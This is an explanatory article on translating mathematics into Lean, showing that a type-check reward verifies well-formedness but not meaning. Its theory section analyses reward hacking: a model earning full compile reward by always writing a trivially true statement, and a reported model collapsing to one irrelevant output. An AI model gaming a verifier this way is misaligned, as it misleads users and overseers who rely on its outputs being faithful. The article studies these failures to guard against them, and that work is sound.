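# When compiling is not enough: type checkers as the only hard verifier in training and evaluation

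## What a type checker decides and what it leaves open

A type checker is a program that decides whether the parts of a piece of formal code fit together by the rules of the language. Programmers have long used type checkers to catch slips such as adding a number to a list. In proof languages, where people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can process, a type checker also decides whether a proof is valid. Checking takes little compute and gives the same result on every run, so people who train or evaluate language models can generate thousands of outputs and sort them without a human marker.

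A type checker can confirm that an output is well formed, but not that it expresses what someone asked for. This matters most when a model translates a mathematical statement from English into a proof language, because the model writes the statement that the checker then accepts. Software engineers met the same problem earlier. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that a proof of a program's correctness shows only that the program meets its specification, the formal description of what it must do, and that a mistake in the specification can be as dangerous as a bug in the code.

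### Lean, Mathlib and sorry

The usual target language for such translation is Lean, which its manual describes as an interactive theorem prover based on dependent type theory. In such a language, every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers, and a function that doubles a number has the type ℕ → ℕ. Mathematical claims are also types, and a proof of "2 + 2 = 4" is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has its declared type, so one program can check both types and proofs.

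Lean's elaborator first turns the text that a person or model writes into a fully explicit expression. It looks up names, fills in types that the writer left out, and reports an error where something does not fit. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the explicit expression and does nothing else. Lean's designers kept the kernel minimal so that bugs in the large body of proof-finding automation around it do not endanger the result.

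Most people who write Lean draw on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics with 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. A translation has to use the exact names of Mathlib's definitions. Many outputs fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics, such as an invented name or an argument of the wrong type.

To compile a Lean file is to run it through these steps, and the file compiles if no error comes up. A theorem in Lean consists of a name, a statement after a colon, and a proof after the sign `:=`. Where the proof is missing, the author can write the keyword `sorry` in its place. Behind `sorry` stands an axiom that, as Lean's documentation warns, can prove anything, so it has no place in a finished proof. It is very useful for checking a statement on its own, though. Three small theorems show what that check covers:

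```lean
theorem true_claim  : 2 + 2 = 4 := by sorry
theorem false_claim : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
theorem no_claim    : 2 + ℕ = 5 := by sorry
```

Lean accepts both `true_claim` and `false_claim`, with the same warning that a proof is missing. It rejects only `no_claim`, which uses ℕ, a type, where a number belongs. When `sorry` replaces the proof, compiling shows only that the statement makes sense as Lean, not that it is true or that it is the statement we wanted.

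### Proving a given statement and writing a new one

The value of an accepted file depends on who wrote the statement. In theorem proving, someone else writes the statement beforehand, and the model supplies only the proof. The task is done if the kernel accepts the proof and the proof does not use `sorry` or another improper axiom.

In 2026, mathematicians and AI companies checked proofs against statements written in advance, so nobody had to wonder whether the provers had made the problem easier. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which its contributors write and review before anyone submits a proof. A formal proof against a statement already in the collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps that had been open since 1939. The same kind of check confirmed a resolution of the Hopf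 problem, on whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. OpenAI's Lean proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up also used the collection's statement, with changes only to technicalities such as imports and notation.

Lean comes with a tool, comparator, for enforcing this separation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI output. A trusted party writes a challenge file with the statements and leaves each proof as `sorry`. The other party submits a solution. Comparator confirms that the solution's statements match the challenge exactly, down to every definition they use, and that several independently written kernels accept the proofs. The manual still lists one assumption that no program can check, namely that the challenge file contains no human error. For example,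 one Erdős problem in *Formal Conjectures* carried an unintended extra hypothesis when an AI system, Aristotle, proved it, though the proof happened not to need that hypothesis.

Statement translation, also known as autoformalization, has no challenge file to compare with, because producing that file is the task. The model receives a sentence in English and returns a Lean declaration ending in `sorry`. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean certifies the theorem the model wrote but leaves open whether the user meant that theorem. If the model left out a hypothesis or changed the conclusion, the compiler will still accept the result.

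Even a completed proof does not show that a formalization matches its source. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formalization that passes the type checker but is not equivalent to its source, and the definition explicitly allows for a completed proof. In that case, the proof is valid but proves a different statement from the one in the source.

Even a flawless type checker would accept a well-formed statement that misstates the intended claim. This problem is separate from flaws that let a checker accept an invalid proof. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, for example, incomplete proofs passed compilation until Vamshi and Yang (2026) audited the proofs' axioms.

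### Two kinds of verifier and four outcomes

A hard verifier is a deterministic program, such as Lean's type checker, whose result does not depend on a model's judgment. A soft verifier is a fallible judge of meaning, usually a language model that assesses whether two texts express the same claim. Translating a statement into Lean requires a soft verifier somewhere because the source is in ordinary language, which has no formal rules for a program to apply. A program can try to prove the new Lean version equivalent to a trusted one, but only if someone has already translated the statement.

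An output is faithful if it expresses the same claim as its source. Two yes-or-no questions, whether an output compiles and whether it has the right meaning, give four possible outcomes. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, arrange them in a grid, shown here with a letter for the number of outputs in each cell:

| | Right meaning | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | Success (*a*) | Semantic-only failure (*b*) |
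| Does not compile | Type-only failure (*c*) | Failure on both counts (*d*) |

With *n* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* outputs in total, the rates are:

- compile rate = (*a* + *b*) / *n*
- faithfulness rate = *a* / *n*
- compile–faithfulness gap = compile rate − faithfulness rate = *b* / *n*

The faithfulness rate counts only outputs that also compile, so the gap is exactly the share of semantic-only failures. In one run by Dai and colleagues on 186 textbook problems, *a* = 95, *b* = 16, *c* = 61 and *d* = 14, so the compile rate was 59.7%, the faithfulness rate was 51.1% and the gap was 8.6 percentage points.

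Text that does not compile has, strictly speaking, no meaning in Lean, so to fill the cell for type-only failures, Dai and colleagues ask their judge whether the output would match the reference if someone repaired it. Often it would, because the mathematics is right and a name or a type is wrong. A compile check rejects these outputs along with the hopeless ones, and it also accepts outputs that compile but have the wrong meaning. Only this second kind of error, the semantic-only failures, enters the gap.

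The gap cannot exceed the compile rate, so a gap of zero can mean either that every output that compiles is faithful or that nothing compiles. It is safer to read the gap alongside both rates, or alongside *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of compiling outputs that are faithful.

The other caution is that *a* and *b* depend on the soft verifier. The gap grows when the judge wrongly rejects good translations and shrinks when it accepts bad ones. Studies also use different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues count an output as faithful if two language models each give it at least 9 out of 10, while Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, require at least 0.7 out of 1 from a single model. Gaps of the same size in the two studies may therefore not be equivalent.

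### A worked example: Putnam 1962 A6

Problem A6 of the 1962 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America, concerns a set *S* of rational numbers. Adding or multiplying two members of *S* always gives another member. For every rational number *r*, exactly one of three things holds: *r* is in *S*, −*r* is in *S*, or *r* = 0. The task is to prove that *S* is the set of all positive rationals.

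Su and colleagues, who trained a model to translate such problems, give the reference version in Lean. Here ∀ means "for all", ∈ "is in", ∨ "or", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not". The remarks after the dashes are added explanations.

```lean
theorem putnam_1962_a6 (S : Set ℚ)
  (hSadd : ∀ a ∈ S, ∀ b ∈ S, a + b ∈ S)        -- sums stay in S
  (hSprod : ∀ a ∈ S, ∀ b ∈ S, a * b ∈ S)       -- products stay in S
  (hScond : ∀ r : ℚ,
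    (r ∈ S ∨ -r ∈ S ∨ r = 0)                   -- at least one case holds
    ∧ ¬(r ∈ S ∧ -r ∈ S)                        -- and no two hold together
    ∧ ¬(r ∈ S ∧ r = 0)
    ∧ ¬(-r ∈ S ∧ r = 0))
  : S = { r : ℚ | r > 0 } := sorry
```

The model's version also compiles:

```lean
theorem putnam_1962_a6 (S : Set ℚ)
  (h₁ : ∀ a ∈ S, ∀ b ∈ S, a + b ∈ S ∧ a * b ∈ S)   -- sums and products
  (h₂ : ∀ r : ℚ, r ∈ S ∨ -r ∈ S ∨ r = 0)           -- at least one case holds
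  : S = {x : ℚ | x > 0} := by sorry
```

The model's version differs in two ways. It merges the conditions on sums and products into one hypothesis, which doesn't change the meaning. It also omits the three lines that forbid two cases from holding together, so "exactly one" becomes "at least one".

Let *S* be the set of all rational numbers. The sum and product of two rationals are rational, so `h₁` holds. Every rational *r* is in *S*, so the first alternative in `h₂` always holds, which makes `h₂` true. But the conclusion that *S* is the set of positive rationals is false, because *S* contains −1. The compiled statement is therefore false. The set of nonnegative rationals is another counterexample, since it also meets both hypotheses. The reference version excludes the set of all rationals because it contains both 1 and −1, and it excludes the set of nonnegative rationals because 0 would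 satisfy two cases together.

Most of the original proof is in the missing lines. Either 1 or −1 must be in *S*. If −1 were, then (−1) × (−1) = 1 would be too, and both cannot be, so 1 is in *S* and −1 is not. Adding 1 to itself repeatedly puts every positive whole number in *S*. If −*m*/*n* were in *S* for some positive fraction *m*/*n*, multiplying it by *n* would put both −*m* and *m* in *S*, which is again a contradiction, so *m*/*n* is in *S*. Its negative is therefore not in *S*, and neither is 0. Almost every step uses the rule that two cases cannot hold together.

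Lean accepted the statement because "at least one of three cases holds" is a valid condition on a set of rationals, and the compiler had nothing to compare it with. The language model that served as judge correctly identified the missing exclusivity, but it also wrongly counted the merged hypotheses as an error. It gave the output 0.5 out of 1, which seems generous for a false theorem.

### Common kinds of semantic-only failure

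A dropped condition is one of several ways for a translation to compile and still be wrong. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, distinguish 28 categories of error. A much shorter list covers the cases that come up most in this field:

- Dropped hypothesis: a set of invertible matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, but one translation that Zhang and colleagues found omits "invertible". Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis and refutes the claim.
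- Changed domain: a Putnam problem concerns the numbers 2^*m* · 3^*n* for all integers *m* and *n*, which come arbitrarily close to every positive real number. A model that Su and colleagues tested allowed only natural numbers as exponents, and that leaves nothing but whole numbers.
- Reversed or one-sided claim: Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reports an "if and only if" theorem that came out in one direction only. A flipped inequality sign belongs here too.
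- Vacuous statement, one that is true for a trivial reason: asked to state that *n* great circles in general position cut a sphere into *n*² − *n* + 2 regions, a model wrote that *n*² − *n* + 2 equals *n*² − *n* + 2.
- Placeholder definition: instead of defining congruent numbers, a notion from number theory, a model in Porto's tests wrote `def CongruentNumber := True`, which compiles and defines nothing.

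Some of these are obvious to anyone who reads the code. *Lean-GAP* (2026), which introduces a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists several that even a text search can find, such as a hypothesis that is just `True`, or a conclusion that something exists, with no condition on what it is.

Other mismatches between a Lean statement and its source are easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The familiar identity *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* therefore fails for *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, where the left side equals 5. Wang and colleagues put such errors in a separate class, in which the statement looks the same as the source but computes something different. A single condition can also be vacuous. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, the source required that a function send every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version required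 only that some such loop exist, which is always true because a loop that never leaves its starting point qualifies.

The kinds differ in what happens when someone tries to prove the statement. Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem claim more than its source, and often makes it false, as with A6. A false statement has no sound proof, so any attempt to prove it will fail, and a search for a counterexample may show why. A vacuous statement claims almost nothing, so a prover finishes it at once and produces a complete, kernel-checked proof with no content. Requiring finished proofs therefore removes false translations but not vacuous ones.

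Human authors make these mistakes too. The contributors to *Formal Conjectures*, who wrote their early statements entirely by hand and now mostly work with AI tools, have corrected 291 statements that did not mean what they should. Two types of error account for 83% of the corrections, and in both, the source text was accurate and explicit and the mistake arose in translation.

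## Theory: why selecting for compilation does not select for meaning

There are two main ways to use a compiler's pass/fail result on a language model's output. One is to generate several outputs and keep one that compiles. The other is to train the model on the result, so that more of its outputs compile. Both raise the compile rate and often the faithfulness rate, but neither selects for the right meaning among outputs that compile.

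### Keeping the first output that compiles

Suppose a model translates a problem into Lean repeatedly, up to *n* times, and we keep the first version that compiles. Let *c* be the probability that one attempt compiles (no longer the count of type-only failures, as in the grid above). Let *q* be the probability that a compiling attempt is faithful. If the attempts are independent, all *n* fail to compile with probability (1 − *c*)^*n*, which gives:

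- compile rate = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*
- faithfulness rate = *q* × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*)
- compile–faithfulness gap = (1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*)

The table uses *c* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.7. Its last column shows the faithfulness rate for someone who can recognise a faithful output and picks one whenever the *n* attempts include one.

| Attempts | Compile rate | Faithfulness rate | Gap (points) | Faithfulness rate with perfect selection |
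|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21% | 9 | 21% |
| 2 | 51% | 36% | 15 | 38% |
| 4 | 76% | 53% | 23 | 61% |
| 8 | 94% | 66% | 28 | 85% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 70% | 30 | 98% |

Both rates rise with the number of attempts, and so does the gap between them. Extra attempts replace failures with accepted files, but 30% of accepted files are unfaithful however many attempts we allow.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, and calls the limit, here *q*, the precision ceiling. An imperfect verifier does almost as well as a perfect one when there are few attempts, as the first two rows show, but with many attempts *q* limits its performance.

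The formula applies to a single problem, and problems vary in difficulty. In one of Iyengar's examples, a model's success rate per try averages 27% across competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of them.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) filtered this way in *FormaRL* when they tested translation models on undergraduate proof problems from textbooks. For each problem, a language model judged the meaning of only the first candidate that compiled. One baseline was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on about 25,000 pairs of English and Lean statements. The last two columns below are calculated from this baseline's published rates.

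| Attempts | Compile rate | Faithfulness rate | Gap (points) | Faithful share of compiling outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 7.5% | 12.9 | 37% |
| 8 | 52.3% | 15.8% | 36.5 | 30% |
| 16 | 63.6% | 21.2% | 42.4 | 33% |

With sixteen attempts, the faithfulness rate almost tripled and the gap more than tripled. If the attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, the compile rate would have been 97%, so here too some problems must be much harder than others. The faithful share stayed near a third, roughly as the formula predicts.

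Huang and colleagues decided against using the language model to choose among candidates because it would still have let wrong translations through. A judge that rejects 80% of wrong translations will reject eight wrong ones in a row only 16% of the time.

When problems differ in difficulty, more attempts can even lower the faithful share. Suppose half the problems are easy, with *c* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, and half are hard, with *c* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.3. After one attempt, 80% of the accepted outputs are faithful. After eight, only 68% are, because a larger share of the accepted outputs comes from hard problems.

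If a wrong output does as much harm as a faithful one does good, the best number of attempts in this example is four. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming, with unit tests as the verifier. When they penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models. They also note that a weak model cannot match a strong one by resampling if the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is above the weak model's ceiling.

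Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, meaning verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. But this holds only when someone else has written the statement to be proved.

Some published figures for repeated sampling assume that a faithful output is always selected if there is one, which filtering by compilation does not guarantee. Su and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of eight outputs is faithful. When their fine-tuned model had eight attempts instead of one, its score on Putnam problems rose from 14.3% to 34.2%, and its compile rate rose from 28.5% to 65.6%. A user who has only the compiler to choose among outputs should expect a score below 34.2%.

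### What a compile reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both Huang and colleagues and Su and colleagues used. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards. An output with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

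*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose four of the eight outputs in a group compile, and two of those four are faithful. Of the four that do not compile, three have the right meaning. If the reward is 1 for compiling and 0 otherwise, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the reward also requires faithfulness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

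| Output | Number | Advantage if the reward is for compiling | Advantage if the reward is for compiling and being faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, right meaning | 2 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 2 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Does not compile, right meaning | 3 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Does not compile, wrong meaning | 1 | −1 | −0.58 |

The compile-only reward reinforces all four compiling outputs equally, whether or not they are faithful, so it gives the model no information about which to prefer. It also discourages outputs that fail only the type check as strongly as the output that got everything wrong. This is partly reasonable, since nobody can use a file that does not compile and the model needs to learn Mathlib's names.

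Once all eight outputs compile, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even if most of the outputs are unfaithful.

Whether equal pushes leave the faithful share unchanged depends on the training method, according to a mathematical model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026). The paper groups a language model's possible outputs for a prompt into modes, or recurring kinds of solution, which compete for probability. If the method penalises each step for moving far from the current model, modes with equal advantages keep the same ratio. Training on compilation then has the same effect as filtering, raising the compile rate towards 100% and leaving *q* unchanged.

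Without the penalty, common modes grow at the expense of rare ones, and the rewarded mode with the highest initial probability eventually dominates. Rad and colleagues derive this for correct modes, but the derivation requires only that the modes receive the same reward, so it should carry over to modes that compile. Suppose a model writes one misreading 15% of the time and three different faithful versions 10% of the time each, and all four compile. The misreading would eventually dominate because it is more common than any single faithful version, even though the faithful versions together are twice as common.

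The best-known result in *Rate or Fate?* is more encouraging. It depends on *J*, the verifier's true positive rate (the share of correct outputs it accepts) minus its false positive rate (the share of incorrect outputs it accepts). If *J* is above zero, training drives out the incorrect outputs, and verifier errors only slow this down. If *J* is below zero, the incorrect outputs take over. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, with artificial noise in the rewards, the outcome changed at *J* = 0, as predicted.

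A type checker scores very well by this measure. If an output counts as correct only when it compiles and is faithful, the checker in the run by Dai and colleagues accepted all 95 correct outputs and 16 of the 91 incorrect ones, so *J* was 0.82. But the result assumes random errors, as if each of the 91 incorrect outputs had an 18% chance of being rewarded. The checker actually accepts the same 16 every time and always rejects the other 75, so the reward does not train the model away from those 16.

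Random verifier errors are fairly harmless. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems and inverted all the test results of randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one percentage point of training without noise, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of its advantages. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the true one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as *p* is below one half. The error does not average out when a wrong statement compiles, because that statement earns the reward every time the model writes it. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent errors.

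Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did test persistent errors. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, with verifiers that they had made faulty on purpose:

- One verifier rejected correct answers in a common format. The models learned to avoid the format, and training was merely slower. This suggests that type-only failures are the lesser problem.
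- Another accepted answers that were only roughly right. By about step 50 almost every output earned the reward, and progress stalled below the level of clean training, much as in the group of eight once everything compiles.
- A third accepted any output containing a chosen word. With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic and levelled off early. With "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

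To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage as the average advantage that outputs with the pattern would get from a perfect verifier. Common patterns tended to produce a plateau when this value was positive and a collapse when it was negative.

In the group of eight, the four compiling outputs have an average true advantage of +0.58, which suggests that training would plateau. But two of these compile with the wrong meaning and have a true advantage of −0.58 each. If they share a habit that the model can learn, such as dropping hypotheses, rewarding it could do real damage. We can't predict which outcome to expect from the verifier's initial error rate. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrongly accepted answers, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer, training went worse than with the full range.

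### The highest-scoring output need not be a translation

A model can get a perfect compile rate without reading the problem. The statement `theorem t : True := by sorry` compiles whatever the source was, so a model that always writes it earns the same maximum reward as one that translates every problem faithfully.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that covers this case. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to a model's possible actions, here its possible outputs for each prompt. Write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for the average rewards that policy π earns under two reward functions (unrelated to the *J* of Rad and colleagues). The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

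*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ can improve one reward and worsen the other. Suppose the first reward is for compiling and the second is for compiling faithfully. Given two problems, π translates one faithfully and fails to compile on the other, so it averages 0.5 on both rewards. Policy π′ writes `True` both times and averages 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, so the pair is hackable.

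Patching the reward, for instance by rejecting any statement that is just `True`, cannot be enough in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if we allow every policy, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. A patched compile check still accepts some wrong statements, so it ranks some policies differently than a measure of faithfulness would.

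The definition is deliberately strict. It counts any change of policy that could raise one reward and lower the other, even if training would never make that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more lenient test, based on a reference point such as the model before training, called the base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if an optimal policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A compile-only reward is hackable under this test too. With *c* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.7, the base model is faithful 21% of the time, while the model that always writes `True` is optimal for the proxy and never faithful.

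Training may not find such an output. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a mode that is very rare at the start would lose to more common ones. But their model treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Since `True` earns the reward on every problem and a faithful translation earns it on only one, training has many more chances to reinforce `True`. This may be why a model that Huang and colleagues trained without a judge of meaning ended up writing the same irrelevant statement each time.

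### When selecting for compilation helps

None of this makes compilation a useless signal. An output has to compile to count as faithful, so the two are correlated from the start. For given *c* and *q*, the correlation across outputs is

√(*q*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *qc*)).

With *c* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.7, the correlation is 0.79, which is high for a proxy. If *q* stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.32 at a compile rate of 95% and to 0.15 at 99%. Selecting for compilation is most useful when most outputs fail to compile, and it loses its usefulness as the compile rate approaches 100%.

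The faithfulness rate for one attempt is *c* × *q*, so raising *c* increases it as long as *q* does not fall too far. If *q* starts at 0.7, raising the compile rate from 30% to 90% improves faithfulness as long as *q* stays above 0.23. Going from 90% to 100% is much riskier, because *q* then has to stay above 0.63. Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a similar curve, in which the true reward first rises along with the proxy and then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

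Compiling might also be evidence that an output has the right meaning, if models make fewer technical errors on problems they interpret correctly. The figures from Dai and colleagues support this only slightly. Of the outputs that compiled, 86% had the right meaning, against 81% of those that needed repair. On these numbers, filtering raises the faithfulness rate almost entirely by discarding unusable files, rather than by favouring outputs with the right meaning.

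The most reassuring evidence from training comes from programming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred stricter ones. After 400 steps, the second copy was only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. About 48% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones were actually wrong. However, the share of such wrong programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already wrote the same ones. Zhang takes this as a sign that training selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests, but does not extend this claim to larger models or longer runs.

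I expect a compile-only reward to do worse than Zhang's lenient tests. Even three tests depend on the task, so a program that ignores the task will usually fail them, but whether a statement compiles doesn't depend on the problem. Filtering is safer than training here because it can only select from outputs the model already writes, so if the model rarely writes `True`, the filter will rarely select it.

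Occasionally using a better verifier may be enough to prevent a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on one training step in ten, the models that had plateaued recovered most of the lost performance. The models that had collapsed still collapsed, but more slowly, and preventing collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step.

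## Validation studies: how well faithfulness can be scored

The share of a measured compile–faithfulness gap that is scoring error depends on how well people and programs can judge meaning. Researchers mainly use five methods to score faithfulness. Human review, language-model judges and back-translation can work from the English source alone. Equivalence proofs and tree edit distance compare the output with a trusted Lean translation.

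### Human review

A human reviewer reads the source next to the Lean statement, looks up the Mathlib definitions it uses, and decides whether the two make the same claim. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, consider this the most reliable method, and they judged every output twice to catch mistakes. Reviewers must know both the mathematics and Mathlib, which limits how many outputs a study can cover.

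Human reviewers often disagree about whether a translation is faithful. Zhang and colleagues had three people grade the same translations from 0 to 10 without seeing the automatic grades, and counted 9 or more as faithful. On a random sample of 59 translations, pairs of reviewers agreed in 75.9–91.1% of cases. On 69 compiling translations that a language-model judge had rejected, a group with more doubtful cases, pairs agreed in only 69.6–74.6%.

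Some of these disagreements may have no right answer. One exercise is to prove that the map sending *x* to (*x*, 1) is an injective homomorphism. The Lean statement is only that `MonoidHom.inl G H`, Mathlib's name for the same map, is injective, but the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. One reviewer gave the translation 10, and the others gave it 7 and 6 because the homomorphism property isn't stated explicitly.

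In other cases there is a correct answer, and the majority of reviewers missed it. Lean checks showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including one that drops the hypothesis *a* ≤ *b* and is false without it. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) found more such mistakes in ProofNetVerif, a set of human-labelled translations released by Poiroux and colleagues. In the part they rechecked, they changed 102 of the 471 "equivalent" labels to "not equivalent", so a scoring method that agreed perfectly with the original labels would have repeated those errors.

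### Language-model judges and back-translation

A language-model judge receives the source, the Lean code and a rubric, and returns a grade with a short explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' rubric, 10 means the meaning matches, 9 allows a tiny mismatch, 7–8 a noticeable one, and 4–6 means the statement lacks a key hypothesis or has the wrong domain. The judge is prompted to ignore the proof, compare quantifiers, hypotheses and domains, and reject placeholder definitions. This method requires no reference translation, so a judge can grade statements that nobody has formalized before.

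Judges can miss small, local edits that change a statement's meaning. In *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made such edits to Lean statements. LeanScorer, a published judge that combines a model's grades for parts of a translation, accepted 42% of the altered statements.

Two judges can also apply very different standards to the same outputs. *FormalScience* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 6,000 yes-or-no judgments, and the correlation between their verdicts was only 0.28–0.37. Qwen was much stricter. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 89–100% of the outputs that Qwen accepted from the two strongest translation models.

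In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement into English, and then a person or another model compares the result with the original text. Both texts are in English, so the comparison requires less knowledge of Lean, but the extra translation can hide an error or introduce one. The error in the matrix example comes from Mathlib's definition of an inverse, so a literal back-translation would still read "closed under products and inverses", as the textbook exercise does. Dai and colleagues note that researchers use back-translation and tree edit distance as separate measures of faithfulness but have never calibrated them against each other at scale.

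### Testing a two-judge rule against people

Zhang and colleagues conducted the most thorough validation of a judge in this field. Their rule accepts an output if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro grade it at least 9 out of 10. They applied it to translations of 227 university-level statements from four textbooks and compared its verdicts with human ones in three audits. Two audits covered their own agent, GPT-5.2 with tools for drafting, searching Mathlib and compiling. The third covered Aristotle, the system that had proved the Erdős problem with the extra hypothesis.

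| Outputs audited | Reviewers | Acceptances that humans confirmed | Rejections that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, sample of accepted outputs | 1 | 67 of 70 (95.7%) | – |
| Agent, all compiling outputs that the rule rejected | 3 | – | 54 of 67 (80.6%) |
| Aristotle, random sample of statements | 3 | 44 of 46 (95.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |

On the Aristotle sample, the rule agreed with the human majority in 54 of 59 cases (91.5%, 95% confidence interval 81.6–96.3%). The rule accepted two outputs that the majority rejected and rejected three that the majority accepted. These errors almost cancelled, so the rule counted 46 outputs as faithful, compared with 47 for the human majority.

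The judges are less reliable when they reject outputs than when they accept them. Six of Aristotle's 13 rejected outputs failed to compile, and the reviewers confirmed only four of the other seven rejections. An earlier study with the same two judges, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), could not have found this weakness because its expert reviewed only accepted outputs. The expert rated 3 of 138 below the threshold.

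LeanScorer did worse on the same 59 cases, agreeing with the majority in 45. Its acceptances were nearly as reliable, with reviewers confirming 36 of 39, but they confirmed only nine of its 20 rejections.

Gemini, the second judge, accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 had accepted across all the systems, so requiring both judges to accept an output gives nearly the same results as using GPT-5.2 alone. Zhang and colleagues also warn that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. A third judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the two-judge rule on 89.2% of the agent's outputs.

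The human reviews have limits too. Two of the three reviewers in the larger audits co-wrote the paper. The count of 44 confirmed acceptances also relies on majority votes. Of the 44 accepted Aristotle outputs that all three reviewers graded, only 32 got at least 9 from each reviewer.

### How many rejections are real errors

The value of a rejection depends on the system that the judge is grading, as well as on the judge. Write

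- *e* for the share of a system's compiling outputs that are unfaithful (1 − *q* in the notation used for filtering),
- *m* for the share of unfaithful outputs that the judge misses and accepts,
- *f* for the share of faithful outputs that the judge wrongly rejects.

The judge correctly rejects a share *e*(1 − *m*) of all compiling outputs and wrongly rejects a share (1 − *e*)*f*. The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

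*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

The table applies this to 1,000 compiling outputs, with *f* = *m* = 10%.

| Unfaithful share *e* | Unfaithful outputs rejected | Faithful outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

In the last row, the judge rejects 10.8% of the outputs when only 1% are wrong, so nearly all of the measured gap comes from the judge's mistakes. In general, fewer than half of the rejections are real errors when *e* is below *f* / (1 − *m* + *f*).

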